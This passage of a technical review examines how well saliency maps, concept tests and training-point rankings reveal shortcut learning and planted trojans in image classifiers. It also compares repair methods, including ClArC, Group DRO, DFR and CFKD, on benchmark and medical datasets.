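The paper concludes that all four methods can reveal a visible artefact that the user already suspects. The first column seems to support this, with guided backpropagation doing best. But the last column shows how well the maps match the tag when the model doesn't rely on it, and the two columns differ by only 0.08 on average. For the dog breeds, the normal model's gradient map matched the tag slightly better than the faulty model's.

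Some of this may come from SSIM, since the mask is blank outside the tag and any map with low values there scores higher as a result. Even so, a bright tag in one of these maps is weak evidence that the model relies on the tag.

### Weak similarity with nothing to compare it with

The column for unknown signals is harder to interpret. For every method except guided backpropagation, the values lie between 0.32 and 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues describe an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak visual similarity, so on images without the tag, the faulty model's maps looked rather different from the normal model's. By the measure's definition, that should be encouraging. They still conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal, which is probably right, but these values aren't enough to show it.

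The SSIM scores lack a comparison between two normal models. Networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights can also produce different speckled maps. An SSIM of 0.37 between a normal and a faulty hand classifier would be a clear sign of a change if two normal ones scored 0.90, but not if they scored 0.38. The study trained five networks for each condition, so it could have measured this.

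Even a real difference between the maps of a faulty and a sound model wouldn't alert an engineer who has only one classifier. She sees a speckled map of a hand and can't tell that a sound model's map would have speckles elsewhere. To compare them, she would need a model she knew to be sound, and she could deploy that one instead. She also couldn't learn from the difference what was wrong, because the map can't highlight a tag in an image that has none.

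Explanations can help people choose between two models. In a text experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones. It was 94.0% accurate on its test set but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% and 69.0%. People who saw explanations of both models side by side usually picked the one that did better on the web pages. Their task was easier than interpreting a speckled saliency map, because the explanations listed words, and it is easy to see that an author's name has little to do with religion.

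### The place where a marker used to be

A model that has learned to rely on an artefact can show visible signs of the fault even on images without it. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by an AI model, Birchfield (2026) trained a small network to distinguish cats from cars, with a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every car picture. A second network learned from the same photographs without the square.

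| | Accuracy, no square | Accuracy, square on every image |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Network trained with the square | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The experiment then recorded how often the map's brightest point fell within the square's 25 pixels, about 2.4% of the image.

| | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network, square present | 0% | 0% |
| Faulty network, square present | 96% | 100% |
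| Faulty network, no square | 56% | 92% |

The last row seems to contradict the idea that maps of clean images can't reveal an unknown signal. Anyone who saw many maps peak in an empty corner would wonder why, even without a second model. Every car in training had the square there, so the network can use an empty corner as evidence for "cat".

The 92% needs a check, though, because it may include blank maps. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so it can produce a blank map, and common functions for finding the largest value return the first pixel, in the top left corner, when all the values are equal. A blank map would therefore count as a hit. Birchfield doesn't say how many maps were blank. There is also no row for the normal network on clean images, though its peaks never fell in the corner even when the square was there. Moving the square to the bottom right and training again would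 show whether blank maps inflated the figure.

A demonstration with cats and dogs suggests that such traces fade when the shortcut is less perfect. In Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022), all the cats in one training set had a watermark in the bottom left corner. For the model trained on this set, most of the 0.5% of pixels with the strongest gradients fell within the watermark's rectangle. However, the corner was less distinct in the saliency maps when the watermark was missing, and a few maps of misclassified cats didn't highlight it at all.

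When only half of the training cats had watermarks, the model still misclassified many unwatermarked cats as dogs, but very few of the saliency maps for those images highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. Google PAIR concludes that saliency maps are bad at showing what is missing. It also notes that the model may have learned cats poorly, in which case some of these errors had nothing to do with the watermark. Adding a watermark to the misclassified cats would distinguish between the two explanations.

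The pneumonia classifier is closer to this second case. Few real artefacts appear in every image of one class and in no others, so an empty corner is usually weaker evidence about the diagnosis than it was in the textbook experiment.

### False alarms

If saliency maps highlight a token whether or not the classifier relies on it, a highlighted token is weak evidence that it does. Suppose 10 of 100 pneumonia classifiers rely on the token, and the maps highlight it for 9 of those 10 and for 45 of the other 90. Then only 9 of the 54 classifiers with a highlighted token, or 17%, rely on it.

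Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured how much the training matters. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. The first version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The second had it on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. The table shows each network's AUC on test images of all three kinds.

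| Trained on | Linked watermarks | Balanced watermarks | No watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked watermarks | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced watermarks | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network had clearly learned the shortcut, since it did much worse once the watermark no longer indicated the class. To see whether the maps showed this, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. They did this for each test image with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, a related version of SHAP, deconvolution and two versions of LRP.

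The presence of the watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the way the network had been trained explained at most 3%. The watermark stood out even in maps from the network that had never seen one in training. One of the LRP versions used the settings with which Lapuschkin and colleagues had found the copyright tag on horse pictures, so the tag's brightness in those maps may partly have been due to its sharp lettering. However, removing the tag also changed the prediction, so their finding doesn't rest on the maps alone.

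Clark and colleagues conclude that a feature's visual prominence affects its importance in the map more than anything the model has learned. The evidence is strong for these five methods, but they are among the most likely to fail in this way. Deconvolution tends to copy edges from the image, and Integrated Gradients and related methods multiply gradients by a difference in brightness. The analysis also ignored the signs of the attributions, and it doesn't show how Grad-CAM or occlusion would have performed.

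A saliency map can also be right to highlight a watermark. The network trained without watermarks did worse on the images where most dogs had one, with an AUC of 0.85 instead of 0.90, so the watermark evidently changed its scores. A faithful map should show that effect, but it still misleads someone who takes the highlighted watermark for a shortcut learned in training.

The 0% in Birchfield's experiment doesn't necessarily contradict this result, because Birchfield counted only the brightest point in each map. The white square could have been the second brightest feature in every map of the normal network, and the count would still have been zero. A person looking at the whole map would have noticed it.

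### Faults without an outline

Saliency maps can miss shortcuts that have no distinct shape. When Adebayo and colleagues planted a blurred background, their known-signal scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. The maps don't highlight the blur even though users in this test know about it and look at images that contain it. Blurring probably causes this by removing the edges that most saliency methods respond to.

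Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested a wider range of artefacts. They trained a network to recognise bird species and planted blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark in the images. For five kinds of saliency map, they measured the share of total attribution that fell on the region the artefacts could affect, and compared it with the share a random map would give a region of the same size. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the methods were not effective for artefacts that people can't readily see.

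Colour causes a different problem. One model in Google PAIR's demonstration classified cats and dogs by the colour of their fur, and its maps highlighted the face and body. These maps may be faithful, since that is where the fur is, but a viewer would conclude from them that the model had learned the right thing. A saliency map shows where a cue is but not which property of those pixels the model uses, so it can make a fault look like good behaviour when the cue is on the object.

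### Concepts that somebody has to list

Global methods avoid some of these problems. TCAV tests how sensitive a class score is to a concept defined by example images. When Adebayo and colleagues gave it examples of the tag and the stripes, it detected both in the faulty models. It was also less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps, because in its results normal models didn't appear to rely on the artefacts. It did poorly on blur, even with examples.

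TCAV didn't help when the tag wasn't among the concepts. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist had marked six parts that doctors inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The normal and faulty models' scores for these concepts did not differ significantly in a statistical test. With so few concepts, the test could easily have missed a difference, but even a difference would not have identified the tag.

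ACE, which extracts concepts automatically, did not reliably solve this in the study's tests. It cuts images into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts, so it can only propose a concept that the segmentation has separated from its surroundings. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Training-point ranking

A third kind of explanation consists of images from the training set. Training-point ranking orders the training examples by how much each one affected the model's prediction for a test image. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so the usual method estimates the effect with an influence function:

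influence of z on t = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(t) is the loss on the test image t, ℓ(z) is the loss on the training example z, and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights change.

In a model with one parameter, if the gradient is 2 for the test image and 3 for the training example, and H is 4, the influence is −2 × 3/4 = −1.5. Giving the training example slightly more weight would therefore lower the loss on the test image. Removing it from a set of 1,000 examples would raise that loss by about 1.5/1,000, or 0.0015. A training example with a gradient of −3 would have the opposite effect.

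If the pneumonia classifier relies on the token, the highest-ranked training images for an X-ray with a token should mostly have tokens too. Someone could notice this without a saliency map, so the method would suit faults that have no outline, such as blur.

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues ran a small test on the bird and dog images whose backgrounds predicted the label. For 50 test images, 91% of the top-ranked training images had the spurious background. This is limited evidence that the method detected the background, because all the training birds were on sky, and a method that ranked birds first for any reason would also have ranked sky backgrounds first.

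Ranking training points worked better on mislabelled examples, where saliency maps had failed. A training image's influence on its own loss tends to be large if its label is wrong, because nothing else in the training data would lead the model to predict that label. When the researchers sorted the training set by this influence, they had to check an average of 11% of it to find each of 50 mislabelled images, compared with about 50% in a random order. They describe the test as preliminary.

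The 2022 study found that the ranking responds to all three planted artefacts, including blur, if the user picks a test image that contains the artefact. Such rankings are commonly judged by the share of top images that belong to the same class as the test image. The study found that this measure can mislead, because the share rose in the faulty models. For a child's X-ray with the tag, the top images were other X-rays with the tag, which all came from the same age group.

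The ranking also may not describe the original model's behaviour. Influence functions can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed them for a simpler linear model trained to imitate the original. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87, but they could still differ in the unusual cases that matter in debugging.

### Two hundred people, told and untold

The 2022 study also tested whether people could use these explanations. It assigned 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to one of two groups. One group knew that the model might rely on spurious signals and the other didn't. They saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or a training-point ranking, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. These are the median ratings:

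| Shown with the predictions | Untold, normal model | Untold, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only participants who knew about the signals and had TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, which is correct if rejection means a median rating below 3. But the explanations also helped somewhat when participants weren't told about the signals. Those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only the predictions rated the two the same.

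TCAV's lead over SmoothGrad is also smaller than the conclusion suggests. Among participants who were told about the planted fault, median ratings of the two models differed by one point with either method, and participants using TCAV rated both models lower. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether one method distinguishes the models better. Training-point ranking did worst at this, with a median rating of 3 for both models.

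A rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a faulty classifier, but it might prompt someone to run another test, which could be enough for debugging.

### Predicting what a model will do

A related line of user studies asks whether a map helps people understand or predict a model. According to the reviews of earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, the results are mostly discouraging:

- Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.
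- Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in a large study on image tasks, found that saliency maps were no more effective than showing the most similar training images.
- Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) and Shen and Huang (2020) cast doubt on whether maps help people to debug wrong predictions or do better at a task themselves.

Unfaithful maps can't fully explain why people miss a model's faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) gave participants a linear model of house prices and its coefficients, which describe it exactly, and they still struggled to spot its mistakes. A better saliency method might therefore not help people much unless it also changed how they used the result.

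The result of Nguyen and colleagues suggests that anyone evaluating a debugging tool could compare it with showing users similar training images, which are easy to find and require no theory of attribution. If a hospital's engineers spot the token just as often by looking through the nearest training X-rays as they do with saliency maps, the maps have added nothing to their search.

### Finding implanted triggers

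Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared attribution with methods that need no images of the fault. They implanted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. A trojan is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong class. There were three types:

- Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image. A smiley face made the network predict "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
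- Four were styles that covered the whole image, such as jaguar fur or wood grain.
- Four were ordinary objects. A fork made the network predict "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

The researchers planted each pasted trigger by altering only one in 3,000 training images. Together, the 12 planted faults lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would not have revealed them.

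One study gave 16 attribution methods an advantage by running them on images that contained a pasted trigger. For 100 such images and two networks, it measured the correlation between each method's map and a mask of the trigger. Only occlusion consistently beat the baseline, an edge detector, though the plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than it on average.

Occlusion suits this test well because covering a trigger makes a large difference. Each trigger was 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, and was enough to change the prediction. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works poorly on very small features and on sets of features. Correlation with a mask is a strict standard, because a map that lights up only the smiley's mouth would score badly but still show a person where to look.

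Feature synthesis methods, which generate a picture that strongly activates a class, had to find the triggers without any such images. Seven existing methods and two new ones produced pictures for each trojan. In ten surveys with 100 people each, participants looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from a list of eight, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best single methods did better than that on average, but none reached 50%. Showing all nine methods' pictures together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method revealed the styles.

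Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis achieves more than saliency maps with less information, but they didn't compare the two directly. They judged the maps by their correlation with a mask and the synthetic pictures by people's answers, so we don't know how many participants would have picked the smiley after seeing 100 saliency maps of images with a smiley. Those participants would probably have done very well, since the smiley was in every picture. But the maps could not have revealed the smiley in a collection of images without one.

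The survey was also easier than real debugging because the correct answer was always on the list. Picking "fork" from a list of eight objects after seeing a generated picture of grey prongs takes much less insight than thinking of forks unprompted. And trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so weaker natural shortcuts may be harder to synthesise.

One of the new methods, SNAFUE, also looked for faults that nobody had planted. It works in four steps:

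1. Generate artificial patches that make the network mistake one class for another.
2. Record the network's internal activity for these patches and for about 265,000 natural ones.
3. Take the 300 natural patches with the most similar activity, leaving out any that the network itself associates with the target class.
4. Paste them into real images and keep the ten that raise the target class's probability the most.

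In an ordinary ImageNet network, this search showed that adding a picture of a cat to an image of an envelope can make the network label it a carton, and that adding a young child to an image of a tandem bicycle can make the network label it a tricycle. This is probably because the training photographs of cartons often include cats and those of tricycles often include young children. Casper and colleagues ran 5,000 such searches between classes that the network easily confuses. In about a fifth of them, the best patch caused the intended mistake at least half of the time.

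These findings are more convincing than a bright region in a map because the last step tests each patch on the network. Nobody had to suspect cats or children beforehand, either. But SNAFUE can only find a feature that is in its collection of patches and that still affects the network's classification when pasted into another picture. A hospital could add crops from its own X-rays, including crops of the tokens, without knowing which ones matter. SNAFUE would still miss blur and other properties of a whole image.

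## Correcting a bias once it is found

Suppose tests have confirmed that the pneumonia classifier relies on the token. The simplest repair is to discard the X-rays that have one and train again. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that this also throws away the useful features in those images, which hurts most when data are scarce. Balancing the token across classes, as the ink study did with ink, wastes less. Other repairs change the training objective, the network or the images, and each needs something different from the diagnosis:

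| Repair | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Penalising attributions | Masks of the regions the network may not use |
| Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) | Images with and without the artefact, to find its direction in activation space |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training image |
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Group labels for a smaller, balanced set |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | An image generator, and a judge of which changes should matter |

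### Penalising attributions

A method called Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) adds a penalty for large gradients in forbidden regions. For two classes, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, write the loss as

classification loss + λ × Σᵢ mᵢ [∂(log p₀ + log p₁)/∂xᵢ]²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the class probabilities, mᵢ is 1 for a forbidden pixel and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, GradMask, penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

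Saturation is a problem here too. When an X-ray shows both the token and the text, the gradient for each can be zero, which makes the penalty zero as well. Anders and colleagues object more broadly that a penalty on the map can't guarantee that the network stops using the region, because a network's maps can change while its predictions stay the same.

### Removing the artefact's direction

ClArC works on a layer's activations. It starts with a concept vector v of length 1 that points from the activations of images without the token towards those of images with it. Delzer and Bender compute v from images of a single class, because otherwise it would partly represent pneumonia. The projective version, P-ClArC, then replaces an image's activations a with

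a − [v · (a − z)] v,

where z is the average for images without the token. With v = (0.6, 0.8), z = (1, 0) and a = (3, 1), the image exceeds the average by 2 along v, so its activations become (1.8, −0.6). All images now have the same value along v, and the later layers can't use it to tell them apart. But if a shadow on the lung partly shares that direction, the projection weakens legitimate evidence as well.

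Augmentative ClArC gives every image the average value of images *with* the token and then retrains the later layers. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) does not change the activations but adds the penalty λ(∇S · v)² during retraining, where ∇S · v is the sensitivity that TCAV measures. Neither method needs a pixel mask, so both can be applied to biases such as a colour cast or a patient's sex.

### Using group labels

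Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It does this by giving more weight to groups whose recent losses were high. A network can easily memorise a tiny group, so the method needs strong regularisation, such as a penalty on large network weights. It can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n images. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 and 0.05 for a group of 392.

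DFR retrains only the last layer, using a set with equal numbers of images from each group. This can only work if the earlier layers already represent the disease. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested this condition with a similar repair that retrains the last layer on edited images. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy reached 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. In a network trained from scratch on another dataset, it was 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for full retraining.

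### Adding edited images

CFKD, introduced in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), corrects the training data with counterfactual images:

1. A generator changes each image just enough to reverse the classifier's decision.
2. A teacher, such as a radiologist, judges whether the disease itself has changed.
3. If only the token has changed, the image keeps its original label. An X-ray of pneumonia with the token erased is still an X-ray of pneumonia.
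4. The developer adds these images to the training set and retrains the classifier.

The original version also adds images in which the disease did change and gives them the new label. Delzer and Bender leave these images out because most of them would enlarge groups that are already large. CFKD needs no group labels, and it can create examples of a group that is missing from the data.

The judge that checks the edited images has to be reliable. Alavi trained networks on bird photographs edited to have random backgrounds, and deliberately included some edits that replaced the bird but kept the old label. When these made up 5% of the edits, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Generators can also leave the type of background unchanged. In Alavi's tests, only 14 to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed it.

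### Five repairs compared under scarce data

Delzer and Bender compared DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | The person's sex |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer metastases in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital |
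| Follicles | Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle |

For each of the first four, they drew 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images, leaving two minority groups with 8 training and 2 validation images each. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other was split 98 to 2, leaving one minority group of the same size. They used Follicles unchanged, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

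They trained one ResNet-18 from scratch on each version and applied all five repairs to each model. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over the four groups. For these results, the methods that need group labels used the true labels.

| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
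| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
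| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

The three explanation-based repairs generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. CFKD was the most consistent, ranking first in six of the nine cases and second in two.

CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC is smaller for the worst group, but both are further ahead of the other repairs. Averaged over the nine cases, worst-group accuracy was 63% for CFKD, 61% for RR-ClArC, 48% for both P-ClArC and Group DRO, 36% for DFR and 22% without a repair. CFKD did poorly on Camelyon17, the case most like the hospital token. Its worst-group accuracy on the symmetric version was 45.9%, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC, and on the asymmetric version it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because it takes an expert to judge whether a generated tissue image is right.

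### How far the ranking can be trusted

Bender is the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD and of its successor, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which Delzer co-wrote. Bender also helped develop the image generator that CFKD used in the comparison. The paper includes the unfavourable Camelyon17 results, but a group with no stake in the method should repeat the study.

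The choice of teacher matters more than the authorship. Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a network trained on a balanced version of each dataset. CFKD therefore benefited from balanced data that the other repair methods lacked, although those methods had the true group labels. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 pictures per dataset, four for each original image, and would sometimes have been wrong.

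The test conditions also put DFR at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend refitting the last layer on images kept out of training, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. In most cases the network had already memorised the 32 images in the balanced set, so almost no loss was left to reduce. On Follicles, with 93 images per group, DFR came within about a point of CFKD. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained. The results are a good guide to repairing a network when counterexamples are very scarce, but not when there are hundreds of them.

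### Group labels found by SpRAy

In practice, nobody hands the developer true group labels. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters saliency maps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine cases. Over those five, average group accuracy was 63.7% without a repair and 85.0% with CFKD, which needs no such labels. The other repairs mostly lost a few points:

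| | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Correcting a network with bad labels can make it worse. On Follicles, RR-ClArC scored 79.8% with the true labels but 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, which is lower than the uncorrected network's score.

SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for Squares, but they got worse as the shortcut became more complex. In one minority group of CelebA Smiling, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to the group belonged there. On CelebA Blond, the clusters followed the colour of the background instead of the person's sex, and on symmetric Camelyon17 they picked out a black bar that covered part of a few images. These may have been further shortcuts, and therefore useful discoveries, but the study didn't test whether they were.

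Even the usable labels depended on knowing the shortcut in advance. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender used that knowledge to draw most of the cluster boundaries by hand.

The tiny validation groups made it hard to choose settings reliably with either kind of label. A network that is right about only 30% of a minority group has a 9% chance of getting both of that group's validation images right. Someone who tries dozens of settings is therefore likely to find one where the network looks repaired only by luck. This affected the ClArC methods most, because they have the most settings to tune.

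### Whether a cleaner map proves the repair

One possible check after a repair is to compute a new saliency map and see whether saliency has fallen on the feature behind the bias. In 2025, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues studied how such changes relate to fairness in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*. They trained networks to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie, applied several repairs, and measured the saliency in a rectangle around the necktie. Their fairness measure was the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate between people with and without neckties.

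Repairs that narrowed the gap tended to move saliency out of the rectangle. The two ClArC methods moved it most visibly, although they don't optimise fairness, and they reduced accuracy somewhat. Adjusting the decision threshold left the maps unchanged because it doesn't change the network. Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that fairness and saliency are linked in both directions.

That correlation across a handful of methods doesn't show that a given network with a clean saliency map has been repaired. Some of the measures also count any fall in saliency as an improvement. For smiling people with neckties, the original network's maps showed strongly negative saliency on the necktie. If the measures keep the sign, a repair that raises a pixel's saliency from −0.5 to 0 counts as a failure.

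Viviano and colleagues provide evidence against relying on the saliency map. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays in which 90% of the ill patients were X-rayed from one direction, then tested them on X-rays in which the link between illness and direction was reversed. Several repairs used boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease. One of them, ActDiff, trains the network to respond the same way when the pixels outside the boxes are shuffled. Overlap measures how well the most salient pixels match the boxes.

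| | AUC | Overlap, gradient | Overlap, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

GradMask gave the best maps of the four, but its network ranked patients no better than chance. ActDiff gave the best diagnoses, although its maps matched the boxes less well than the unrepaired network's did. In an artificial task where the shortcut was a small square, better maps came with better predictions. The results probably differ because the direction of the X-ray beam changes the whole image, including the pixels inside the boxes, so a map can highlight the right area even when the network is using the shortcut. A token in a corner is more like the square, but the developer can't be sure that it was the only trace of the hospital in the image.

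### Testing the repaired classifier

Checking whether the correction worked requires testing the model's predictions, because a saliency map can't settle it. One test is worst-group accuracy on new images, with accuracy reported separately for pneumonia patients without the token and healthy patients with it. Each group needs far more than two images.

The second test is to insert the artefact. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation images, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. For the pneumonia classifier, the developer would compare how often adding the token switches a diagnosis to pneumonia (its spurious score) before and after the repair.

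Redundant shortcuts are a reason to record changes in the class score as well as changes in the prediction. Alavi trained networks on images with eight redundant shortcuts and altered one shortcut at a time. The other seven usually kept the prediction the same, so counting changed predictions detected no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas measuring score changes detected all eight. The insertion test is also not enough by itself, since a network that classifies every patient as healthy would pass it.

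### Repairs that expose a second shortcut

A classifier can pass both tests for the token and still depend on the hospital's printed text. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that the usual evaluation covers only known shortcuts, and that removing one can lead a model to rely on others.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of cars in which both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually matched the type of car. Repairs that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other. Alavi found a similar effect in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark:

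- Correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading.
- Correcting for the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading.
- Worst-group accuracy still rose, from 66.5% to 93.4% with the first repair, 85.8% with the second and 98.2% with both.

Alavi explains this with a linear model in which each cue adds to the score if it agrees with the true class and subtracts from it if it doesn't. Suppose the lung shadow counts for 2, the token for 3 and the text for 2.5, and the classifier is right when the total is positive:

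| | Before the repair | Token removed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text is misleading | 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Token and text are both misleading | 2 − 3 − 2.5 = −3.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The first group goes from right to wrong because the token had been compensating for the text. The weight of the text hasn't changed, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the network now relies on the text more. The worst case improves but is still wrong.

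Reporting accuracy only for the worst group would hide the damage to the first one, so Li and colleagues measure it separately for each combination of misleading cues. This again requires knowing the cues. Correcting one shortcut may make a second easier to find, because the first no longer masks it. In one of Alavi's runs, an automatic search through the network's mistakes found the watermark only after the background had been corrected. A hospital that has dealt with the token should therefore check the repaired classifier's errors again.
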